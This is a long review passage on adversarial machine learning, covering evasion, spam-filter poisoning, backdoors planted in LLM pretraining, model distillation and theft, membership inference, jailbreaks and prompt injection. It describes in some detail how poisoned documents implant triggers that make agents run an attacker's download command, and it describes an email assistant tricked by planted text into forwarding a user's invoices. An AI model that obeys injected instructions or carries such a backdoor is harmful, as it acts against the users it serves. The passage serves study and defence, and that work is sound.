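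Once trained, AdvGAN's generator no longer needed access to the target and made 1,000 adversarial examples in under a hundredth of a second. The one-step gradient method took 0.06 seconds, and an attack that optimised each picture separately took over three hours. On handwritten digits with an ε of 0.3, AdvGAN succeeded 98.3 per cent of the time. It still succeeded 91.1 per cent of the time without the term for the discriminator, the part that makes it a GAN. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a similar attack, P-ATN, that trains a generator with no discriminator.

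AdvGAN also took first place in a public contest to attack the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, though the classifier still labelled 92.76 per cent of the digits correctly in the black-box test.

### People who try to fool a model

Some test sets are called adversarial because people collected them by trying to fool a model. Typically, a contributor writes a question or finds a photograph, sees the model's answer, and keeps trying until the model makes a mistake. Other people then check what the right answer is. Contributors may choose almost any input, but they cannot change the model or its training data.

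If contributors to a dataset keep only the inputs that fooled one model, that model will score close to zero on the set, however good it is on ordinary inputs. A newer model may be just as easy to fool but score much higher, because nobody has searched for its mistakes. People collecting the examples are attacking the model with its owner's permission, and their inputs fit Goodfellow's definition of adversarial examples. Afterwards the set is fixed, so the attacker has moved first. Goodfellow considers that case not much more interesting than ordinary data augmentation.

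Red-teaming is a broader term for authorised attempts to make a system fail. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. Vassilev and colleagues define it as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. Some of these flaws appear without an adversary. If testers find that a bank's chatbot quotes the wrong interest rate to honest customers, they have found an inaccuracy, which is outside the field. But finding wording that makes the chatbot reveal another customer's details is an attack on a learned system, and a thief could use the same words. The term "red-teaming" describes who is testing and with whose permission, so a red-team test may or may not belong to adversarial machine learning.

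The table applies the narrower definition of the field, which requires an attack or a defence.

| Method | Adversary | Aim | Part of the field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial network | A second network, the discriminator | Produce realistic data | No |
| Domain-adversarial training | A domain classifier in the same network | Accuracy on data from a new source | No |
| Virtual adversarial training | A calculated perturbation | Accuracy with few labels | No, but it borrows the field's methods |
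| Self-play | A copy of the program | Skill at a game | No |
| Adversarial online learning | Whatever chooses the sequence | Low regret | Only if the sequence comes from an attacker |
| AdvGAN | An attacker who trains a generator | Fool a target classifier | Yes |
| Adversarially collected test set | Contributors | Find and measure errors | Yes during collection; afterwards it is a fixed test |
| Red-teaming | Authorised testers | Find flaws | Only when testers exploit what the system has learned |

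## The attacks the field covers

In an evasion attack, an attacker alters an input to fool a trained classifier. Adversarial machine learning also covers attacks that corrupt the training data, copy a model, reveal whose records were used to train it, or make it waste computing power. Several of these attacks succeed without the model misinterpreting an input, which limits the comparison with optical illusions.

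### The 2011 classification

Huang and colleagues sort attacks by influence, security violation and specificity.

Attacks can be classified by their influence, meaning whether the attacker can affect what the model learns. A causative attack does this through the training data. An exploratory attack targets the model after training, usually by sending it inputs and observing its outputs.

The security violation is the kind of harm an attack does. An integrity attack gets something harmful past a detector. An availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable. A privacy attack extracts confidential information from the learner. The 2006 version of the scheme had no privacy category.

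Attacks range in specificity from targeted to indiscriminate. A targeted attack concerns one input or a few, while an indiscriminate attack can succeed through any error of the right kind. A spammer who misspells "lottery" to get any spam at all past a filter is making an exploratory, indiscriminate integrity attack.

### How NIST recast it

Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive and generative AI separately and classify attacks by stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. The goals include the three older violations, defined more broadly. Generative AI has a fourth, "misuse enablement", which means getting around the restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use.

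NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning lists six attacker capabilities for predictive AI. An attacker may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs to the finished model, or the source code, or may only be able to send the model queries. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction, because the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds control of outside resources, such as web pages that a model reads while it works.

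| 2011 term | 2025 term | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Training-time attack, or poisoning | Now includes direct tampering with the model or its code |
| Exploratory | Deployment-time attack | Divided into evasion, privacy attacks and attacks on computing time |
| Integrity | Integrity violation | Any output that serves the attacker, not only a missed threat |
| Availability | Availability breakdown | Now includes slow service as well as too many errors |
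| Privacy | Privacy compromise | Now includes theft of the model itself |
| Targeted or indiscriminate | No separate heading | Survives in names such as "targeted poisoning" |
| No separate heading | Attacker's knowledge | White-box, gray-box or black-box |
| None | Misuse enablement | New, for generative AI |

The older terms are still in use. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for assessing the risks to a particular system, lists specificity alongside stage, objective and knowledge. The terms are also easy to mix up. Kakkad and colleagues summarise the 2011 scheme but say that an integrity attack aims to cause false positives (false alarms), when Huang and colleagues meant false negatives (missed threats).

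In the NIST scheme, a white-box attacker knows the model, its training data and any defences. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers assume it mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can usually evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters.

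### How a dictionary can ruin a spam filter

The attack by Nelson and colleagues on SpamBayes is a causative availability attack. It makes the filter block legitimate mail until the user stops using the filter and sees the spam as well, without the attacker having to disguise it.

SpamBayes starts by giving each word a score:

r(w) = s(w) / ( s(w) + h(w) )

Here s(w) is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and h(w) is the share of legitimate messages that do. A word found only in spam scores 1, and a word found only in legitimate mail scores 0. Because a score based on two or three messages is unreliable, the filter then pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, x:

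f(w) = ( k·x + n·r(w) ) / ( k + n )

where n is the number of training messages that contain the word and k sets how strong the pull is.

To judge a new message, the filter takes up to 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and combines them by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent pieces of evidence:

I = (1 + H − S) / 2,  with H = 1 − χ²( −2 Σ log f(w) )

χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution, with two degrees of freedom for each word, and S is the same as H with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). H is close to 0 when more words have low scores than chance would explain, and S is close to 0 when more have high scores. The result, I, therefore runs from 0 for clearly legitimate mail to 1 for clear spam. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

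The attacker sends the victim messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. Nelson and colleagues assume that the victim's organisation regularly retrains its spam filter on the mail it receives, and that the attack messages go into the training set marked as spam. The label is correct, but it makes the filter count every ordinary word in those messages as a word that appears in spam.

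Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. The word "meeting" appears in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, and "surveyor" appears in 20 legitimate messages and 2 spam messages. Both words have a raw score of 0.09. The attacker then adds 101 spam messages, about 1 per cent of the new total, each containing both words. "Meeting" is now in 151 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises only to 0.23. "Surveyor" is in 103, and its score rises to 0.83, because 20 legitimate messages are too few to outweigh the 101 new ones.

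Suppose a legitimate email has ten telling words, five like "meeting" and five like "surveyor". Without the small correction for rare words, the attack raises its overall score from almost 0 to 0.62, so the filter marks it "unsure". If all ten words were like "surveyor", the score would be 0.99 and the filter would mark it as spam. Rare words are the easiest to corrupt, but each one appears in few future emails, so the attacker does best to include as many different words as possible.

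Nelson and colleagues tested this on a public collection of 92,189 emails, in which most of the legitimate ones came from the energy company Enron. They used either an English dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most common words in posts to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Adding 101 attack messages based on the Usenet list to 10,000 other messages made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. The dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and common misspellings that people use in emails.

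The attack is less subtle than the figure of 1 per cent suggests because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, the messages are enormous. When the Usenet messages made up 2 per cent of the training set, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so an administrator who looked at message sizes would notice them.

One defence trains a small filter with and without each new message, and rejects the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse at recognising legitimate mail. On a validation set of 50 messages, each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every attack message in a small test and rejected no ordinary spam.

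Vassilev and colleagues describe this as a white-box attack, but in the basic dictionary version, the attacker needs to know only which language the victim reads.

When a poisoned filter blocks a genuine email, the mistake comes from what the filter learned about the email's words. The email is unaltered and the filter detects its words correctly, so the filter is more like a person who has been told lies than a person looking at an illusion.

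### Poisoning aimed at a chosen target

An attacker who wants to block one particular email needs far fewer words. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam that names the rival, its products and its staff, and waits for the filter to learn from it.

The simulation of this attack used a training set of 5,000 messages, 300 attack messages and 20 target emails. When the attacker guessed only 30 per cent of the words in the target, the filter changed its classification of 60 per cent of the targets. The defence that had caught every dictionary message failed against this attack because it detects harm to the classification of mail the filter already has, and the target email has yet to arrive.

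Poisoning can also cause a detector to miss attacks, which makes it an integrity attack. Huang and colleagues studied a system that learns how traffic on a network normally varies and raises an alarm at unusual surges. Their attacker adds irregular traffic along the route it plans to flood later, so that the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal. In the "Boiling Frog" version, the attacker adds a little more each week. Within a few weeks, increases of 5 or 15 per cent a week made the later flood much harder to detect. Increases of 1 or 2 per cent took many more weeks but were less likely to attract attention.

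With images, the attacker often cannot choose the labels, because somebody else checks the pictures. One way around this is a "feature collision", in which the attacker makes a picture that any person would label "dog", but whose features inside the network almost match those of a particular cat photograph. Training on the picture, with its correct label, moves that cat to the dog side of the decision boundary. The poison picture is much like an adversarial example, since the network represents a dog as if it were a cat, but the attacker does not alter the photograph that the finished model gets wrong.

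### Backdoors

A backdoor is a response that an attacker plants during training and sets off later with a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues trace the method to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabeled them as a class of their choice. The trained classifier put any image with the patch in that class. Backdoors are the only attacks in the NIST scheme that require control of both the training data and the later input.

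Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so its test accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor. The attack works only if the model correctly detects the trigger patch. The error is in the response the model has learned to give to the patch. People who know about the patch can see it as well as the model can.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned training data it takes to compromise a large language model. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

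A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. Earlier researchers had measured poison as a share of the data, which implied that larger models would be harder to attack. On these results, the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which would offset the dilution. They found the same pattern when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

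This is consistent with the limit that Kearns and Li proved, which concerns the share of training data that is corrupted. Their adversary tries to lower a learner's accuracy on ordinary examples, where clean data counteract the corrupted data. A backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger, and clean data rarely contain it, so they do little to counteract the backdoor.

### From gibberish to an attacker's commands

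Souly and colleagues' backdoors produced gibberish, which is only a nuisance, and they did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a much more dangerous backdoor, whose planted response was a command that fetches and runs a program from the attacker's website. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer.

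In the more successful version, the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. The attacker would not have to plant it later, because the company's own computers would be full of such paths. The poisoned documents looked like routine technical writing and stated a false rule about what to do when such a path appeared. After clean training, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, even the largest model reached only 10.5 per cent.

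The poisoned agents never produced the command on an ordinary set of test requests without the trigger. Before the clean training, those of the largest size averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 for an unpoisoned model.

At 0.1 per cent, the poison was about 100 million tokens, compared with roughly 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. A more complicated response seems to need much more poison, although the attack still occasionally succeeded when Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens.

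Clean training sometimes removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning about 90 examples, 2 per cent of those used to teach models to refuse harmful requests, made the models comply with more than 90 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. A later round of clean training, in which the model learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, disabled the backdoor. The same kind of training barely affected the backdoor Hu and colleagues had planted. One possible reason is that clean training on refusals directly opposes a backdoor that stops a model refusing, but has little to do with file paths.

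Poisoning the training data looks feasible. Dataset publishers often distribute lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a lapsed domain on the list and change its content. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a typical training collection, and a larger share than Hu and colleagues used.

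The attacker in these cases has to act first, so the developer can inspect both the data and the model before release. Goodfellow thought this order usually favours the defender. However, nobody can read all the data when it runs to 100 billion tokens.

The documented real attacks are simpler, and they targeted systems that kept learning after release. Vassilev and colleagues list three. In 2016, users took less than a day to teach Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, to write abuse. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's filter. Someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, and caused it to misclassify that family.

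### Copying a model

In model extraction, the attacker uses a secret model's outputs to learn its parameters or build a good imitation. Suppose the toy classifier of dogs and cats is available online and returns exact probabilities. A picture that is black except for one white pixel has a score equal to that pixel's weight. A "dog" probability of 0.5025 means the weight is +0.01, and 0.4975 means it is −0.01. By submitting 10,000 such pictures, one for each pixel, the attacker can recover the whole model.

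Neural networks are harder to extract. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Jagielski and colleagues showing that exact extraction is impossible, and that even finding a different network with the same behaviour is computationally prohibitive in general. Attackers can still recover parts of a network. Carlini and colleagues used only queries to recover one layer of some commercial language models and the width of the models' internal layers. More often, attackers settle for a model that performs about as well as the original.

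With language models, this usually means distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google has described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

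Some attackers want the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Companies keep this reasoning hidden because it is especially useful for training. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes operators who obtained it by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

Defences have improved quickly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. A Japanese news report, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), states that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

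These figures come from the companies that say they are the victims, and China has publicly rejected the accusations, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports. The article also describes a method that is harder to block, in which developers can buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, without querying the model themselves.

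Extraction does not require a single wrong answer. The better the model's answers are, the more useful they are to the thief.

### Finding out whose data a model learned from

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was included also learns that the person has the disease.

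Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a record was in a model's training set, works because training often lowers the loss more on the training examples than on new ones. The simplest version, by Yeom and colleagues, computes the model's loss on the record and compares it with a threshold, such as the average loss on the training set. If the average is 0.10 and a patient's record has a loss of 0.02, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training set. This is only a guess, because some new records are easy to classify too.

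More elaborate attacks allow for that by training "shadow models" on similar data, some with the record and some without, and checking which group the real model resembles. Early versions needed thousands of shadow models. Vassilev and colleagues report that the simple threshold does about as well as the shadow-model attack when the attacker has to keep false positives rare.

False accusations matter because most people are not in any given training set. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of a million took part in a medical study, and an attack correctly flags half of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 500 participants and 9,990 other people, so about 95 per cent of its accusations are false. If it wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 non-participants, about five in six accusations would be true.

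The main defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the result much. In its original form, it guarantees that

P(result with the record) ≤ eᵇ × P(result without it)

for every possible result, where b is the "privacy budget". With a budget of 0.1, including someone's record can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. Smaller budgets require more noise and usually cost accuracy, so organisations often choose large ones. The 2020 US census used 19.61. Put into this formula, that would allow a result to become more than 300 million times as likely, which is hardly a guarantee at all. The real protection may be much better, because the formula covers the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend also testing a model by attacking it. Differential privacy protects the training data and does not prevent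 anyone from copying the model.

In property inference, another privacy attack, the attacker estimates a fact about the whole training set, such as the share of records from one group of people. In data reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the records themselves. Language models can also repeat private details word for word. Vassilev and colleagues cite tests in which some models revealed details such as email addresses more than 8 per cent of the time, although the models sometimes attributed them to the wrong person.

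In membership inference, the model may classify every record correctly, but its slightly excessive confidence on some records reveals that they were in its training data.

### Attacks that waste computation

An energy-latency attack uses inputs that make a model do as much computation as possible, which slows the service for other people or raises its owner's costs. The attacker only needs to send queries. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have developed such attacks for many vision and language tasks.

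The toy classifier is immune, because it does the same 10,000 multiplications for every picture. A language model runs once for each token it writes, so a 2,000-token answer takes about 100 times as many runs as a 20-token answer. An attacker therefore looks for short requests that lead to long answers.

This kind of attack did not fit the 2011 definition of an availability attack, which required a flood of classification errors. Every answer may be right, but the answers arrive late or cost too much.

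### What practitioners know

The people who build and protect these systems know some of these attacks better than others. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals in security, privacy and machine learning for their 2026 study of industry and academia. Five had found security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects they had worked on. Of the eight who had experience with neural networks, five chose poisoning as the attack that best described what someone could do to such a network, two chose altered inputs, and one chose reverse engineering of the model.

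Kakkad and colleagues report that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, and that a background in machine learning made no such difference. The evidence for this is thin. With 12 people, the p-value (the probability of a link this strong arising by chance) was 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for work experience in machine learning, which are close. The researchers ran six such tests, so one or two low values could easily be luck. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent about whether education or work experience in privacy was linked to concern.

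The study also included 15 students, most of them specialising in information security, who tried two hacking exercises. In one, they had to poison a bakery's chatbot until it mixed up the products. Only one of the 15 had previously learned anything about adversarial machine learning from such exercises, while nine had learned about cryptography that way. Afterwards, more of them rejected the idea that machine learning and security are unrelated.

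Kakkad and colleagues cite larger studies with similar findings. Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that most machine-learning engineers and security responders lacked the skills to protect these systems. Boenisch and colleagues studied 72 practitioners and found that they had little awareness of the threats because their priority was getting a system to work. Bieringer and colleagues found that people in small companies often could not distinguish attacks on machine learning from ordinary security problems.

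A company needs to know more than how the attacks work to decide which ones to worry about. Shapira and colleagues complain that most technical evaluations measure how well an attack works in isolation, not whether a real attacker could carry it out against a particular system. They start by asking the system's owner who the likely attacker is, what that person can access, and how much harm each kind of failure would do. For example, if a shop trains its model only on its own sales records, a stranger who edits Wikipedia poses little threat, but an employee who can edit those records may be a serious one.

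## Whether attacks on language models and AI agents belong to the field

A spam filter labels each email as spam or not spam, and for almost any email one of those labels is right. An attack succeeds when the filter gives the wrong one. A language model isn't limited to a fixed set of answers. It can write a poem, a legal letter or a computer program, and people may disagree about whether a particular reply is harmful. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly runs a language model, carries out the actions the model writes, such as a web search or a payment, and adds the results to the text the model reads next. An agent's error can therefore send money to the wrong account.

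Researchers now study attacks on both under the name of adversarial machine learning. Whether the name fits depends on how the attacks work.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Developers usually train a chat model first to predict the next word, then on sample answers and on people's choices between better and worse answers. In this later training, the model also learns to refuse some requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce something its developer has tried to prevent. The attacker is normally the person using the model.

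In a prompt injection, someone adds text to a model's input that is meant to override the instructions of a more trusted party. The attack takes advantage of the way software assembles that input. For example, a travel company that builds an assistant on another company's model writes standing instructions, called the system prompt. Its software places them before whatever the customer types, and the model receives everything as one text. The injection is direct if the customer types it, and indirect if an attacker plants it in a web page, email or document that the model will read while working for somebody else.

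Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise new messages, and one message contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward the user's invoices to a stranger. The sender needs no access to the assistant, because anyone can email the user. If the model treats the sentence as an instruction rather than as part of the message, the assistant will forward the invoices. Vassilev and colleagues also describe planted text that slows a system down, falsifies its summaries, or makes an email assistant send the same text to all the user's contacts, spreading like a computer worm.

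The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap because the first describes what the attacker achieves and the second describes how the attacker's text comes to influence the model. An attacker can therefore plant a jailbreak in a web page.

### From "abuse" to "misuse"

NIST published the first edition of the guide by Vassilev and colleagues in January 2024, although its document number includes the year 2023. The second edition followed in March 2025. According to NIST, the main revisions were a restructured section on generative AI and an index of attacks. Both editions list a fourth kind of violation for generative AI, but they define it differently.

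The first edition of NIST's attack taxonomy has a category called "abuse", in which an attacker repurposes a system for their own ends, for example to produce hate speech or malicious code. The second edition renames the category "misuse enablement" and limits it to attacks that get around a technical restriction imposed by the system's owner. In SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, Vassilev explains that the new name was meant to cover a wider range of exploits and to match other standards.

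The new category covers more methods, including further training that removes a model's refusals. But its definition is narrower in that the attacker must get around a restriction. If a fraudster asks an unrestricted model to write a scam letter, that is abuse under the first wording but not an attack under the second. The second wording fits the field better, since the fraudster is using the model as a tool rather than attacking it.

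Other changes also moved the boundary:

| Subject | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Defined by its result, such as unauthorised actions or prohibited text | Defined by its mechanism, the joining of untrusted text to a trusted party's prompt |
| Adversarial example (glossary) | Makes a model misclassify | Makes a model misclassify or misbehave |
| Scams and false information spread through planted text | Mostly abuse | Integrity violation |
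| Agents | One item in a list of common practices | A short section of their own |
| Unsafe model files | A section of their own | No section |

Some downloadable models are unsafe because their file formats can run an attacker's code as soon as somebody opens them. This danger doesn't depend on what the model has learned. In the second edition, Vassilev and colleagues include supply-chain attacks in the field only if they exploit the statistical, data-based properties of machine learning.

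### Whether jailbreaks fit the definition

A jailbreak usually meets the field's definition, because the refusals it defeats are something the model has learned.

Vassilev and colleagues describe two weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. The first is "mismatched generalization". A model learns to handle an enormous variety of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it can carry out some requests that are unlike anything it learned to refuse. An attacker who uses such a request deliberately breaks the assumption that new inputs resemble the training examples, as does an attacker who alters a stop sign. The second weakness is "competing objectives". Developers train the same model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and the attacker looks for inputs that make it follow an instruction instead of refusing.

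Some of these attempts look more like persuasion than like anything done to a classifier. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists social engineering, the manipulation of people into breaking rules, among the techniques that succeed against language models. Although this attack also works on people, it works on a language model through learning: the model responds to an appeal somewhat as a person would because it learned from text that people wrote. A good fake fingerprint would fool even a system with hand-written rules, but nobody could persuade such a system to make an exception.

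A jailbreak falls outside the definition when the restriction it bypasses is not learned. If a website blocks requests with a fixed list of banned words, a user who gets past it by misspelling a word has defeated an ordinary program. The same is true of a user who gets past an age check with someone else's password.

### Whether prompt injection is ordinary software security

Prompt injection is harder to place. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. A carelessly written website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

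Language models lack this separation because they receive instructions and data as words in one text. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt priority and to ignore instructions in documents, but the model learns this separation from examples, so the separation may hold on most inputs and fail on others. Prompt injection belongs to both subjects because it exploits a design flaw that is familiar in software, while the success of a particular injection depends on the model's training.

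Security practice also treats it as both. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, mentions EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let planted text extract data without user action. EchoLeak is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In spring 2026 the United States and its allies advised organisations to manage the risks of agents within established cybersecurity frameworks, according to National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release "Careful Adoption" Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026). But participants at a NIST workshop that May warned that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss prompt injection, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports.

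Some defences need no machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume prompt injections are possible and limit the damage they can do. For example, an assistant without permission to send email can't forward invoices, whatever text it reads.

Agents bring further risks, only some of which belong to adversarial machine learning. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from January 2026, separates flaws that agents share with other software, such as weak login checks, from risks that come from the model. The model may read adversarial text, it may have learned from poisoned data, or it may take harmful actions even without an attack. Adversarial text and poisoned data fall within the field. Weak login checks belong to ordinary security, and harmful actions without an attacker are a problem of training and control.

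In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published guidance that uses a similar boundary. It defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction.

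NIST may group the risks differently in its general guidance on responding to incidents. It is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The guidance could then place jailbreaks alongside accidental failures, although the 2025 taxonomy classes jailbreaks as attacks.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to study than altered images

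The field's older methods do not transfer easily to the new attacks. By 2025, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic and ETH Zurich had argued that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on classifiers. Jailbreaks are the first of their six case studies.

A small change to an image is a successful attack if the classifier gives the wrong label, but a jailbreak succeeds only if the reply is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Early experiments searched replies for certain phrases. Researchers now usually have another language model judge the reply, but many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Attackers may be able to fool the judge too. A defence that filters replies much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score, because both miss the same harmful replies.

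Human judges do not remove the difficulty, since someone without expertise can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. A harmful reply also doesn't always reveal a weakness. For example, a user who supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing new.

The attacker's limits are also unclear. With images, the limit ε on how much the attacker can change the input helps keep the correct answer the same. But when a developer forbids a language model from producing certain output, the ban applies whatever the input, so the attacker's text doesn't need to stay close to an original. Researchers therefore let the attacker write almost anything. Some also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make an attack on an image classifier trivial, because the attacker could train it to be wrong.

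Searching for the worst input is harder too. A gradient shows whether to make each pixel slightly brighter or darker, but words can't be adjusted by small amounts. Researchers also have no exact loss function for harm, so their programs optimise a substitute. Rando and colleagues say the resulting search is close to random and human experts often find stronger attacks than the programs do. This weakens adversarial training, which needs a strong automatic attack at every step. Developers can train against known attacks, but they can't be confident that these include the worst ones.

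Even a careful experiment may be impossible to repeat, because companies change their models without announcing it and may block a published attack without fixing the weakness behind it. Researchers testing a defense must also check that the model is still useful, since a model can resist every attack by refusing every request.

### The case for simpler objectives

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, came to similar conclusions independently. They begin with a general measure of how much an attacker can change a model's output:

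worst change = max{ d( f(x), f(x′) ) : x′ is permitted }

Here f(x) is the output for the original input, x′ is an altered input, and d measures how different the two outputs are.

For a classifier, d can be 1 if the label changes and 0 if it does not, and the permitted inputs are those within ε of the original. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the difference in meaning between two sets of replies, or on which inputs to permit, so the formula does not define a measurable quantity for language models.

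Schwinn and colleagues also point out that a useful check on experiments with image classifiers doesn't work for language models. With no limit on ε, every attack on an image classifier should succeed, but automated attacks on language models often fail with no limit on the text, even against undefended models that people can jailbreak by hand. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a language model is safe.

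Another problem is that robustness scores reflect developers' choices as well as models' resistance to attack. Some benchmarks count copying protected text as a security failure. If a developer never restricted copying, the model may copy such text without any attack and get a lower robustness score as a result.

Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to report each kind of harm separately, choose narrow problems with measurable answers, and work on models that others can download and test. Rando and colleagues also favour smaller, well-defined problems. They accept that showing a real weakness can be valuable even when nobody can measure the harm exactly, but ask researchers to say whether they are trying to show such a weakness or to advance scientific understanding.

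The two papers together suggest this comparison:

| | Small changes to an image | Jailbreak | Prompt injection against an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | A wrong label | A reply the developer forbids, which may be open to dispute | An unauthorised action or disclosure |
| What limits the attacker | No pixel may change by more than ε | No agreed limit | Control of only part of the input, but no agreed limit on what it contains |
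| How researchers find strong attacks | Mostly by following the gradient | Often through human experts | Mostly with hand-written text |
| How they measure success | Share of images misclassified | Judgement by people or another model | Often by checking what the agent did |
| Whether others can repeat the test | Usually | Often not, if the model is closed | Often not, if the model is closed |

Prompt injection has a clearer measure of success than jailbreaking, because testers can check whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email. But testing requires a realistic imitation of the agent's working environment, including tools and accounts, which takes a lot of work to build.

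### Replies to the pessimists

Rando and colleagues present several objections to their own argument. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally stopped studying a toy game. They could have defined a similar game for language models, for example by allowing the attacker to add only a fixed number of words, but most chose to study attackers who, like real ones, have no such limits.

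This is a good reply to anyone who misses the old setting for its own sake. Work on jailbreaks also addresses Goodfellow's complaint that the toy game was unrealistic, but it does not address the complaint about measurement. Researchers can work on a realistic problem and still be unable to tell whether this year's defence is better than last year's.

A second objection is that stopping jailbreaks may be easier than making a classifier robust. A classifier must not label a picture of guacamole "cat" but must still use that label for cats, while a language model should never give instructions for making explosives. Rando and colleagues respond that the same knowledge can take so many forms that it is hard even to define what a model must never output.

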